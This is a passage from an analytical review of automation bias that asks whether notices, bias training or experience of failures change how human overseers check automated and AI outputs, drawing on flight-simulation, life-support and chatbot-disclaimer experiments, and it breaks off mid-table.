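People find the same bias easier to see in others than in themselves. In the last study, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenters then told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. In 15 of 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. After reading about self-serving judgements of this kind, students in those pairs thought that the score had influenced their partner's opinion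 more (4.30 out of 7) than their own (3.57). An overseer who has just taken a course on automation bias might likewise notice it more readily in colleagues than in their own work.

Pronin (2007) later traced the blind spot to two main sources, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. People judge their own bias largely by introspection, although bias mostly operates outside consciousness, and they assume their perceptions directly reflect reality. Introspection seems especially unhelpful for detecting automation bias. An overseer who asks herself whether she deferred to the machine will remember reading its recommendation and agreeing with it, but she can't recall contrary evidence from a file she never opened.

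The blind spot doesn't cover every weakness. The students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be better at predicting when they would finish their work. Pronin and colleagues attribute this partly to feedback, since a missed deadline is hard to overlook. The airport survey supports this explanation. Travellers thought they were less prone than others to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but not to biases that people usually discover eventually. The seldom-noticed biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of lacking feedback from that of vanity. If feedback is at least part of the explanation, showing overseers the failures they missed should make them more willing to admit to automation bias.

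Admitting to a bias does not correct it, however. Pronin and colleagues remark, from their own experience with late manuscripts, that knowing about the planning problem doesn't seem to prevent the next missed deadline. Their experiments measured what people said about themselves, not whether they corrected their biases. A person could deny being biased and still check more carefully after reading a notice, perhaps to show that the denial was right. The blind spot is therefore good evidence that people will not apply a general description of a bias to themselves, but only indirect evidence of how they will behave.

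### How trust forms

The theory of trust suggests another obstacle, which would remain even for a perfectly humble overseer. Lee and See use a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which information and experience shape a person's beliefs about a system. Those beliefs produce an attitude (trust), which leads to an intention to rely on the system or not, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A warning acts at the start of this sequence and can lose its effect at any later step. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. Similarly, an overseer may doubt a recommendation and intend to check it but have no time to open the file.

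Lee and See sort the beliefs relevant to trust in an automated system into three kinds: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (what its designers intended it for). A statement that the system can make mistakes is about performance. A notice about automation bias fits none of these kinds because it describes the user, so a reader could accept all of it without changing their opinion of the system.

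Lee and See use "resolution" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability, and "specificity" for how closely that trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If an aid is much better at simple claims than complicated ones, an overseer who trusts it equally on both has trust with low resolution. A general warning might lower her trust on both kinds of claim, which could bring her average trust closer to the aid's actual reliability without helping her choose which claims to check.

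In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed another widely used account, which distinguishes a person's general disposition to trust automation, trust that comes from the situation, and learned trust. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considers it the most detailed framework on how the field of application might affect trust. Learned trust begins before the first use, with the system's reputation and whatever people have heard, and then changes with the system's performance. A notice in the manual therefore contributes to the trust people bring to their first day, but everything they see afterwards can revise it. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes the way trust builds up and changes during use as not fully understood.

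What people are told about an automated system can have lasting effects, although there are good reasons to expect their own experience to matter more. Experience is firsthand, concerns the particular system and tasks, and keeps accumulating, whereas a notice is usually about systems in general. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated warehouse job in which experimenters told participants that the automation was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, when it was 75 percent reliable for everyone. Participants who had heard 60 or 75 percent went on to underestimate its reliability, while those who had heard 90 percent came closer to the truth. All three groups had the same experience, so the statement must have made the difference.

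It is puzzling that participants who had heard the correct figure guessed low, because neither the statement nor the automation's record gave them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people often expect automation to be perfect and therefore give its visible errors too much weight. If so, seeing a failure may influence people more than being told about failures. But Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changes in participants' trust and in their estimates of reliability did not significantly predict how well they performed or how many automation failures they caught.

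Experience with automated systems is also less useful when people cannot tell which system they are using. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes with help from an automated aid and told them after each trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment, each session had a single aid, correct either 82 or 50 percent of the time. In the second, aids of differing reliability appeared in random order. Performance then depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether its current suggestion was right. Offices that use several AI tools, or one tool that its provider keeps updating, may resemble the second experiment more than the first.

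### A worked example

A sensible person could read a warning, believe it, and change nothing, because checking can take more time than it saves. In an invented example, an overseer needs 3 minutes to check one of a system's outputs, checking catches 60 percent of errors, and an error that gets through takes 240 minutes to fix. If a proportion *p* of the outputs is wrong, each check saves an average of *p* × 0.6 × 240 minutes, or 144*p*. That is more than the 3 minutes the check takes only if *p* is above about 2.1 percent.

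The overseer begins by believing that 1 output in 10 fails, as firmly as if she had seen 10 outputs, 1 of them wrong. She adds each new output to this count, so after 190 apparently correct outputs she has 1 failure in 200. She then receives a warning that the system makes mistakes, and she gives it as much weight as 10 more outputs, 2 of them wrong.

| When the overseer makes her estimate | Failures and outputs counted | Estimated error rate | Time saved by a 3-minute check |
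|---|---|---|---|
| First day, no warning | 1 in 10 | 10% | 14.4 minutes |
| First day, after the warning | 3 in 20 | 15% | 21.6 minutes |
| After 190 apparently correct outputs, no warning | 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 0.7 minutes |
| After 190 apparently correct outputs and the warning | 3 in 210 | 1.4% | 2.1 minutes |

The late warning almost triples her estimate of the error rate, and a questionnaire might well show a drop in trust. But checking would still take more time than it saves, so she has no reason to start checking. On the first day, the same warning raises her estimate from 10 to 15 percent, and she would have checked at either rate.

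With the early warning, her estimate takes 124 apparently correct outputs in a row to fall to the 2.1 percent threshold, instead of 38. She makes 86 more checks as a result, but after that the warning no longer makes a difference, even if she remembers it perfectly.

These results depend on how much weight she gives the warning. If she treated it as 20 outputs with 4 failures, the late warning would raise her estimate to about 2.3 percent and make checking worthwhile again, though only for another 20 correct outputs. The example shows that a late warning can still help, but that its effect shrinks as the record grows, and that a credible warning with a specific error rate is much more likely to work than a vague one.

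An operator's record of how well an automated system performs may not be accurate, because an error she doesn't catch looks to her like a success. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours, unnoticed by the crew, after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. To the crew, each of those hours would have seemed like more evidence that the system worked.

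Suppose the system's true error rate is 3 percent, high enough to make checking worthwhile. Since checking catches 60 percent of errors, she will discover one in about 1.8 percent of the outputs she checks. She has an even chance of finding nothing in the first 38, concluding that checking isn't worthwhile, and stopping. From then on, the errors surface in somebody else's work, if at all, and her estimate of the error rate keeps falling. With the first-day warning, she would make 124 checks before giving up, and the chance of finding nothing would be only about 11 percent. The best argument for warning people early may be that the warning, although it wears off, can keep them checking until they catch a real error.

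Highly reliable systems make this kind of discovery almost impossible. Gouraud and colleagues write that operators tend to underestimate the possibility of failure in systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who worked with such a system for 20,000 hours would have about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it fail.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer loses all 240 minutes, but often a claimant, a patient or another department loses most of that time. If only 60 of the minutes were hers, checking would save her time only above an error rate of 8.3 percent, and her estimate would reach that threshold after two correct outputs. For everyone affected as a group, the threshold would still be 2.1 percent. A notice that makes her estimate more accurate does not narrow the gap between these thresholds, though one that makes her care about the claimant might.

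### Whether it is a mistake to check less

If the system fails only once in 200 outputs, the overseer in the example is right not to check, because checking 200 outputs would take 600 minutes and save about 144. The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, arguing that operators should be judged against an ideal rate of checking. In their view, many experiments on complacency had shown only that people miss things. The objection also applies to awareness measures, since a warning that doesn't change a well-informed overseer's behaviour may not have failed.

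In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, an everyday notion that feels like an explanation because everyone recognises it. If the only evidence of a crew's complacency is the warning light they missed, calling them complacent merely renames the event. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people could stretch it to cover almost any accident. They wanted researchers to break complacency down into things they could measure.

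Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had already done much of this. They argued that trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one) can be measured separately from performance and used to predict it. Eye tracking is the clearest example for complacency. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they used automation than when they worked by hand. Researchers can observe this before anything fails, so they don't have to infer complacency from the missed failure it is meant to explain.

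The reply seems right about laboratory research, but it is less help to an accident investigator or a court, who usually has only the missed failure and some time stamps. It also doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because showing that people look less with automation does not show that they look too little. Showing that requires weighing the benefits of a check against its drawbacks, as in the example, using the true error rate and counting the losses of everyone affected. An overseer who checks as often as this comparison justifies isn't complacent. Even if she checks less, she may be acting reasonably given what she has seen and what she personally stands to lose, and telling her about a flaw in human psychology would address neither cause.

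### Four predictions

Together, the theories imply that general notices will do little to change experienced users' behavior. Such notices leave most of Wilson and Brekke's conditions unmet, readers tend to apply them to other people, and a long run of good results outweighs them. The notices could still change how much trust people report. An overseer whose estimate rises from 0.5 to 1.4 percent would report less confidence but check just as rarely, so a study that measured only trust would overstate the benefit. People who are new to a system, or whose estimate is already close to the point where checking is worthwhile, should respond more. A large and lasting increase in checking among experienced users after a vague notice would be strong evidence against the theory.

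Experiencing failures should do more than a warning, as long as people find out that the system has failed. The counting model alone does not predict this, because if a failure counted as one more output, a single failure after 190 successes would raise the overseer's estimate of the failure rate to only 1 percent. That is less than the warning raised it, and it would take four failures to make checking worthwhile. The prediction depends on people giving extra weight to errors they have seen, as the warehouse experiment suggests, and on the feedback that weakens the blind spot. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a paper on remedies for another bias, quotes the view that decision makers may not recognise their own fallibility "until they are personally confronted with it". Giving extra weight to these errors could also lead people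 to reject good advice.

Cues about particular cases should also work better than general notices because they show the overseer where to look. Suppose 6 of 200 outputs are wrong, and a cue marks 20 outputs, including 4 of the wrong ones. Checking all 200 takes 600 minutes and saves 864, a net gain of 264 minutes. Checking only the marked outputs takes 60 minutes and saves 576, a net gain of 516 minutes. The overseer can follow the cue without lowering her opinion of the system or admitting to any bias. These benefits depend on the cue being informative. If it marked 20 outputs at random, it would be no better than a general notice and could lead her to neglect the other 180.

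Finally, the effects should fade. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has suggested that people can learn to recognise a bias when prompted but will not do so in ordinary work, where nothing prompts them. The counting model implies fading even without forgetting, because each apparently correct output weakens the warning a little more. The effect of experiencing a failure should also fade, but more slowly. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing people who use a system heavily after a course with people who barely use it. Forgetting would make the effect depend on how many weeks have passed, whereas the system's good record would make it depend on how many correct outputs people have seen, so heavy users would lose the benefit first.

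## Laboratory experiments on training and instructions

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions in the laboratory, where they can plant errors and count how many people follow them. Much of the early work came from a NASA-funded project by Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center.

### How much an aid misleads people who know it can fail

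*Automation*, Skitka's final report on the project, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked alone on a simplified flying task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but said that the map and gauges were always accurate. They could check any direction by looking at another part of the same screen.

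Each student faced 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes. The aid was silent for six of these events and gave a wrong direction for another six.

| Type of event | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

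The figure of about 6 is the total minus the other two rows. Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6 because of it, so they did better with it overall. But they followed 65 percent of its wrong directions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

These students knew that the aid made mistakes, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice saying so. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directions by a similar amount. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66. They reported this feeling after the flights, though, so their answers may partly describe how they had just behaved.

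### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's next experiment compared different instructions. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and worked on multiplication problems. Over four flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directions.

Everyone heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the instruments were always right. The rest of the instructions took one of three forms:

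- The normal instructions said that students could check the aid's directions against the instruments.
- The verification instructions said that they must check every direction.
- The bias training said that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors, and described how to prevent them. It also told students to check every direction.

Students followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong directions with the normal instructions, 3.31 with the verification instructions, and 2.59 with the bias training. The bias training cut commission errors by about a third compared with the normal instructions. This is direct evidence that telling people about automation bias shortly before a task can change what they do.

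It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning about the bias. The students with bias training were also told that they must check everything, so the fairest comparison is with the verification group, which made only 0.72 more errors on average. Skitka reports that this difference was statistically significant, but her figures are not quite consistent. She gives a test statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the instructions, whereas the three groups' averages and spreads imply about 3.8, assuming groups of equal size. At 3.8, the bias training still does significantly better than the normal instructions, but its advantage over the verification instructions could plausibly be due to chance.

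The bias training did not reduce omission errors, although it covered them and told students to watch the instruments even when the aid was silent. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce. The training probably did not help because a wrong direction gives students something to check, while a missed event gives them no prompt. They have to be looking at the gauges already, and the joystick task competes for their attention. Omission errors were also less common to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

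Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid. The prompt made no significant difference to either kind of error, as one would expect, since it looked the same beside right and wrong directions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference either.

Skitka analysed only the two kinds of error in this experiment, so her results don't show whether the bias training also made students ignore correct directions. If the aid was right 88 times and wrong 6 times, as in her earlier experiment, ignoring two more of the 88 correct directions would outweigh the benefit of following 1.25 fewer wrong ones.

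Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published what appears to be the same experiment in 2000, and also concluded that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a parallel study, conducted at NASA Ames with professional pilots in two-person crews. They found that automation bias persisted despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. The best predictors of pilots' performance were how well they did on a control flight and how important the event was. After a false engine-fire warning, some crews also showed "phantom memory" of signs that confirmed the fire, though no such signs had been present, and a pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having checked.

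The reported benefit of training about automation bias was found in students, so the pilot study does not show that the same lesson would help professionals. According to the summary of an earlier conference paper on both studies, this training reduced students' omission errors, but the 2000 article and Skitka's figures show the opposite. The summary probably names the wrong kind of error, since Skitka gives each group's average number of commission errors.

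*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states in its summary that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the students with bias training still followed 43 percent of the wrong directions. But this does not mean that instructions have no effect.

### Being told about failures or experiencing them

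Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin asked whether people learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from hearing that it can fail. They used a simulated spacecraft life-support system whose five subsystems controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operator had to supervise the aid, carry out the repair and take over if the aid failed.

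Operators in the simulation could see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the previous four minutes only by clicking on each one, and each reading disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers could therefore track which readings each person had opened without relying on anyone's memory, and compare them with the readings needed to confirm a particular diagnosis.

In an experiment first presented in 2006, Manzey, Elin Bahner and Hüper gave some of the 24 participants false diagnoses during training and told a comparison group only that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

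In their full 2008 article, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recommended this kind of training to reduce complacency, but warned that it might not remove it completely. Participants who followed a false diagnosis during the test tended to have checked less. This suggests that training that increases checking should also reduce commission errors, but the evidence is indirect, because people who check thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways.

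Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite failure, in which the aid raises no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students for two four-hour sessions each and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. In the first session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. In the second, the researchers introduced the aid and told all the students that it could fail and that they should cross-check the system.

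During an hour of training with the aid, every student dealt with ten faults. In the group that heard only the warning, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten correctly. In the experience group, it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. Students had to write down every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so those in the experience group could not overlook the aid's failures.

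The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last. Meanwhile, the students had to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
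| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all students because the groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The experience group opened about a third more readings while everything appeared normal, and was much better at catching the first fault the aid missed. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other (a few students had no usable result). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is based on very few people.

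The warning-only group caught up after the aid failed once during the test. Eight of its students overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but only two overlooked the second, which came three faults later. Although these students had heard beforehand that the aid could fail, most of them started to catch its misses only after it had failed during the test. Because every student in the experiment heard the warning, the results can't show whether it helped, but they do show that students still had much to learn from experiencing a failure.

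More checking may not fully explain the result, because students who caught the first fault that the automation missed had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it. Bahner and colleagues tested so few students that they could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Alternatively, experience may have taught students to recognise a developing fault in readings that both groups had open.

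### Why most students still followed the false diagnosis

Before the false diagnosis appeared, all of the students had worked through two faults that the aid had missed, and the experience group had seen two more during training. Even so, 17 of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair. Missed alarms had made them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, but had not made them more sceptical of its diagnoses.

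About 80 percent of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to test it. The other 20 percent had opened them all and followed it anyway. Training people to check more could help the first group, but it would do little for the second, who already had the contrary evidence on the screen. Those students may have needed practice in interpreting the readings, or a reason to trust their own interpretation over the aid's.

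Students who later rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings while dealing with the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed it. How closely students watched the system between alarms did not predict who would follow the false diagnosis. Students who made omission errors were also no more likely to make a commission error. Bahner and colleagues concluded that the two errors are independent, although 23 students are too few to rule out a modest connection.

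In the Berlin experiments, false diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses, and missed alarms led them to monitor the system between alarms, but neither lesson carried over to the other task. The advantage is that people can become wary of one weakness without losing confidence in everything else the aid does, which Lee and See call high specificity. The drawback is that a training course has to include every important kind of failure, so its designers must know in advance how the system will fail.

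In contrast, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Bahner and colleagues mention this conflict but don't resolve it. If distrust does spread, showing people one dramatic failure in a training course might make them check everything, but they might also stop using functions that work well. If it doesn't, a course that demonstrates only wrong answers will leave people just as likely to overlook a missing alarm.

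Skitka's results don't contradict the Berlin results. Her students were told about both kinds of error but improved only on commission errors, where the aid gave them something to check. The Berlin students made fewer omission errors after seeing for themselves that the aid could fail to raise an alarm. Telling people about a tendency seems to help least when they have to remember, without a prompt, to look for something.

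*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two later experiments in which an aid's failures affected people more strongly than experience of it working reliably did. This also fits the prediction that people give extra weight to errors they have seen.

### Whether trust changed too

Skitka's test of instructions and the Berlin experiment on missed alarms measured behaviour, not trust. Bahner and colleagues expected experience to work by lowering trust, because earlier research had found that even a single failure could reduce it dramatically. Their sources for this include the three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). But the main evidence in the Berlin experiment came from mouse clicks, so it is unclear whether students opened a reading out of distrust, habit or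 a wish to do well.

If missed alarms had lowered the students' trust in the aid as a whole, and that trust had determined how much they checked, they should also have checked its diagnoses more carefully. Their clicks show that they didn't, which rules out this explanation. Their trust may have fallen only for the alarm, or they may have learned a routine of looking around the system without changing their opinion of the aid. Separate questionnaire items about the alarm and the diagnoses could have helped to distinguish these two explanations, but a single rating of trust in the aid probably would not have.

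Skitka's first experiment gives a more direct reason to keep the two outcomes separate. Her students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directions. Lowering their opinion of it further might have made them more cautious, but they already doubted it enough to justify checking the gauges. They lacked the habit of checking, or the willingness to act on what they saw.

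### Short sessions, student volunteers and frequent failures

Experiments like these are useful for testing whether a measure can change behaviour at all, because the experimenters knew which directions were wrong, gave every group the same task and could attribute differences to the instructions or the training. Skitka's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that telling people about automation bias never helps.

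They are much less informative about how long the benefit lasts. Her students began their flights soon after hearing the instructions, and the Berlin students took the test in the same session as their training with the aid. Bahner and colleagues found no significant decline in checking over the first nine faults of the test, but those faults covered only about an hour of work, which is too short to show whether the benefit fades over months.

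The students were also new to the aid, so these experiments may overstate how much the same instructions would affect an experienced operator. But the students had little at stake, since Skitka's received course credit, Bahner's were paid 40 euros, and no real pilot or patient depended on them. People with more to lose might take the training more seriously, or might already be checking as much as they can.

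In the flying task, a check took only a glance, and the instruments were always right. Checking took more effort in the life-support simulation, but the readings were still only a few clicks away. An insurance overseer who needs three minutes and a claimant's file for each check has more reason to skip it, and the file may be as unreliable as the aid. Training that produces a few extra glances in a laboratory might therefore produce fewer extra checks in an office. However, many students failed to check even when it was this easy, which is strong evidence that lack of time is not the only cause of over-reliance.

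Skitka's students may also have guessed what the experiment was measuring, because hearing that people over-rely on automated aids just before being given one makes the purpose fairly clear. Guessing this could have made them check more during the session without changing how they work elsewhere. The problem is smaller in the Berlin experiment, because both groups heard the warning about failures.

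The negative results are less certain than they seem because the samples were small. With 11 or 12 people in each group, even if a course reduced the share who followed a false diagnosis from 90 to 60 percent, the difference would usually not be statistically significant. The finding that missed alarms in training had no effect on commission errors therefore rests partly on the two groups' nearly identical results and the similar amount of checking they did beforehand.

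Finally, the aids failed unusually often. Skitka's first one was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and the one in Berlin failed on 3 of 14 faults. Frequent failures remind people to stay alert and make checking more worthwhile. But researchers plant so many because rarer failures would take too long to observe. At the Berlin experiment's rate of 14 faults in 100 minutes, a participant whose aid failed on one fault in 200 would need an average of about 24 hours at the screen to encounter one failure.

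## Experiments with warnings on AI answers

Most people encounter awareness measures as small print near a chatbot's answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This offers much less than the bias training in Skitka's laboratory. It describes the system rather than the reader, and it doesn't specify which information to check. Researchers can easily test it, though, by showing it to a random half of their participants and comparing the two groups.

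*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that give plausible but false answers. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. It also separates attempted from successful verification, since a user can open a source and still overlook the error. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked but missed the error.

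Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. That conclusion rests largely on three experiments, whose results differ in important ways.

### The standard ChatGPT notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit both of the diagnoses offered. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct, and the student could switch. A random half of the students saw the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes displayed prominently with this feedback.

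Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3 percent rate without the warning, that interval includes rates with the warning from about 8 percent to about 32 percent, so although the trial found no effect, it could easily have missed a useful one.

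The students also took little of the advice to begin with. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The result is therefore weak evidence of how warnings affect people who accept most of what a chatbot tells them.

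Both diagnoses fitted each case, so switching to the AI's was not clearly a mistake, and students could not have proved the advice wrong by checking it. The trial therefore measured how readily students took advice rather than over-reliance. There was one hint that the warning made students think harder. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60 percent of the warned group tended to explain why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

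### Fewer errors accepted, but no better judgement

A disclaimer changed behaviour in an experiment that Bo, Wan and Anderson published in 2025. The 400 online participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated numbers from images. They had advice from a language model, some of it wrong. The researchers tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and advice that implied the answer without stating it.

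Blanchard and colleagues report that all three measures reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice.

A fair summary of this experiment is that the measures made people more cautious but not more discerning. Blanchard and colleagues call it the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That reading seems strange because, by their own classification, the experiment examined reliance and not scepticism, and reliance changed.

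Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, treats these as two separate quantities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias is their general readiness to accept an answer. Suppose a user accepts 90 percent of a chatbot's right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. A disclaimer then makes her more cautious without making her better at telling them apart, and she accepts only 31 percent of the wrong answers. Under the theory's standard model, she will also accept only 70 percent of the right ones. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, her mistakes rise from 20 (12 wrong answers accepted and 8 right ones rejected) to 30 (6 and 24), much as the insurance overseer's did after her course.

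Spearing and colleagues (2025) used a warning to try to discredit AI as a source before participants read AI-generated misinformation. The warning lowered participants' general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the effect of the specific false claims on their reasoning.

Telling people where a system fails appears to work better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three areas. This fits the earlier prediction that specific cues should do more than general notices. But someone has to find the pattern of failures first, and the description may become outdated when the provider updates the model.

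### Placement and trust ratings

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice or information about finance, health and AI. Todkar varied how prominent the disclaimer was: paragraphs had none, one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs stated that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete".

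Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for ordinary type and 3.12 for no disclaimer. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants who saw no disclaimer still gave its influence a middling score, which casts doubt on the measure.

Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. Todkar reports how trust varied with the subject and with persuasive phrases, but doesn't compare paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, so the survey can't show whether disclaimers reduced trust. Respondents also weren't asked to verify a claim or make a decision.

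One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. We can't tell from one remark how common the reaction is, but it is plausible, since people often trust an adviser more for admitting weaknesses. To test it, researchers would need to compare trust with and without the disclaimer, and see whether people who trusted the system more also checked it less.

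### Cognitive surrender

Any warning also has to counter people's readiness to adopt a chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest.

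Three experiments with 1,372 participants used adapted versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

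The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time.

That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without it got 54 percent of the questions wrong. Some people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, or had already made it before asking. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large. It includes questions on which people never consulted the chatbot, so the drop was probably larger on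 the questions where they did.

Participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77.0 versus 65.3 out of 100), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they encountered more faulty advice. People who reported more trust in AI were much more likely to follow it when it was wrong. This suggests lowering trust could help, but participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

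In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each question. This changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. Shaw and Nave did not test a warning, but a warning gives people much less information than such feedback, so it seems unlikely to remove the effect of faulty advice on its own.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

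People who doubt a chatbot's answer but don't have a better one can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people do this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

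In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask a language model declined 6 percent. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

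| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminder at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, reminder at each question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
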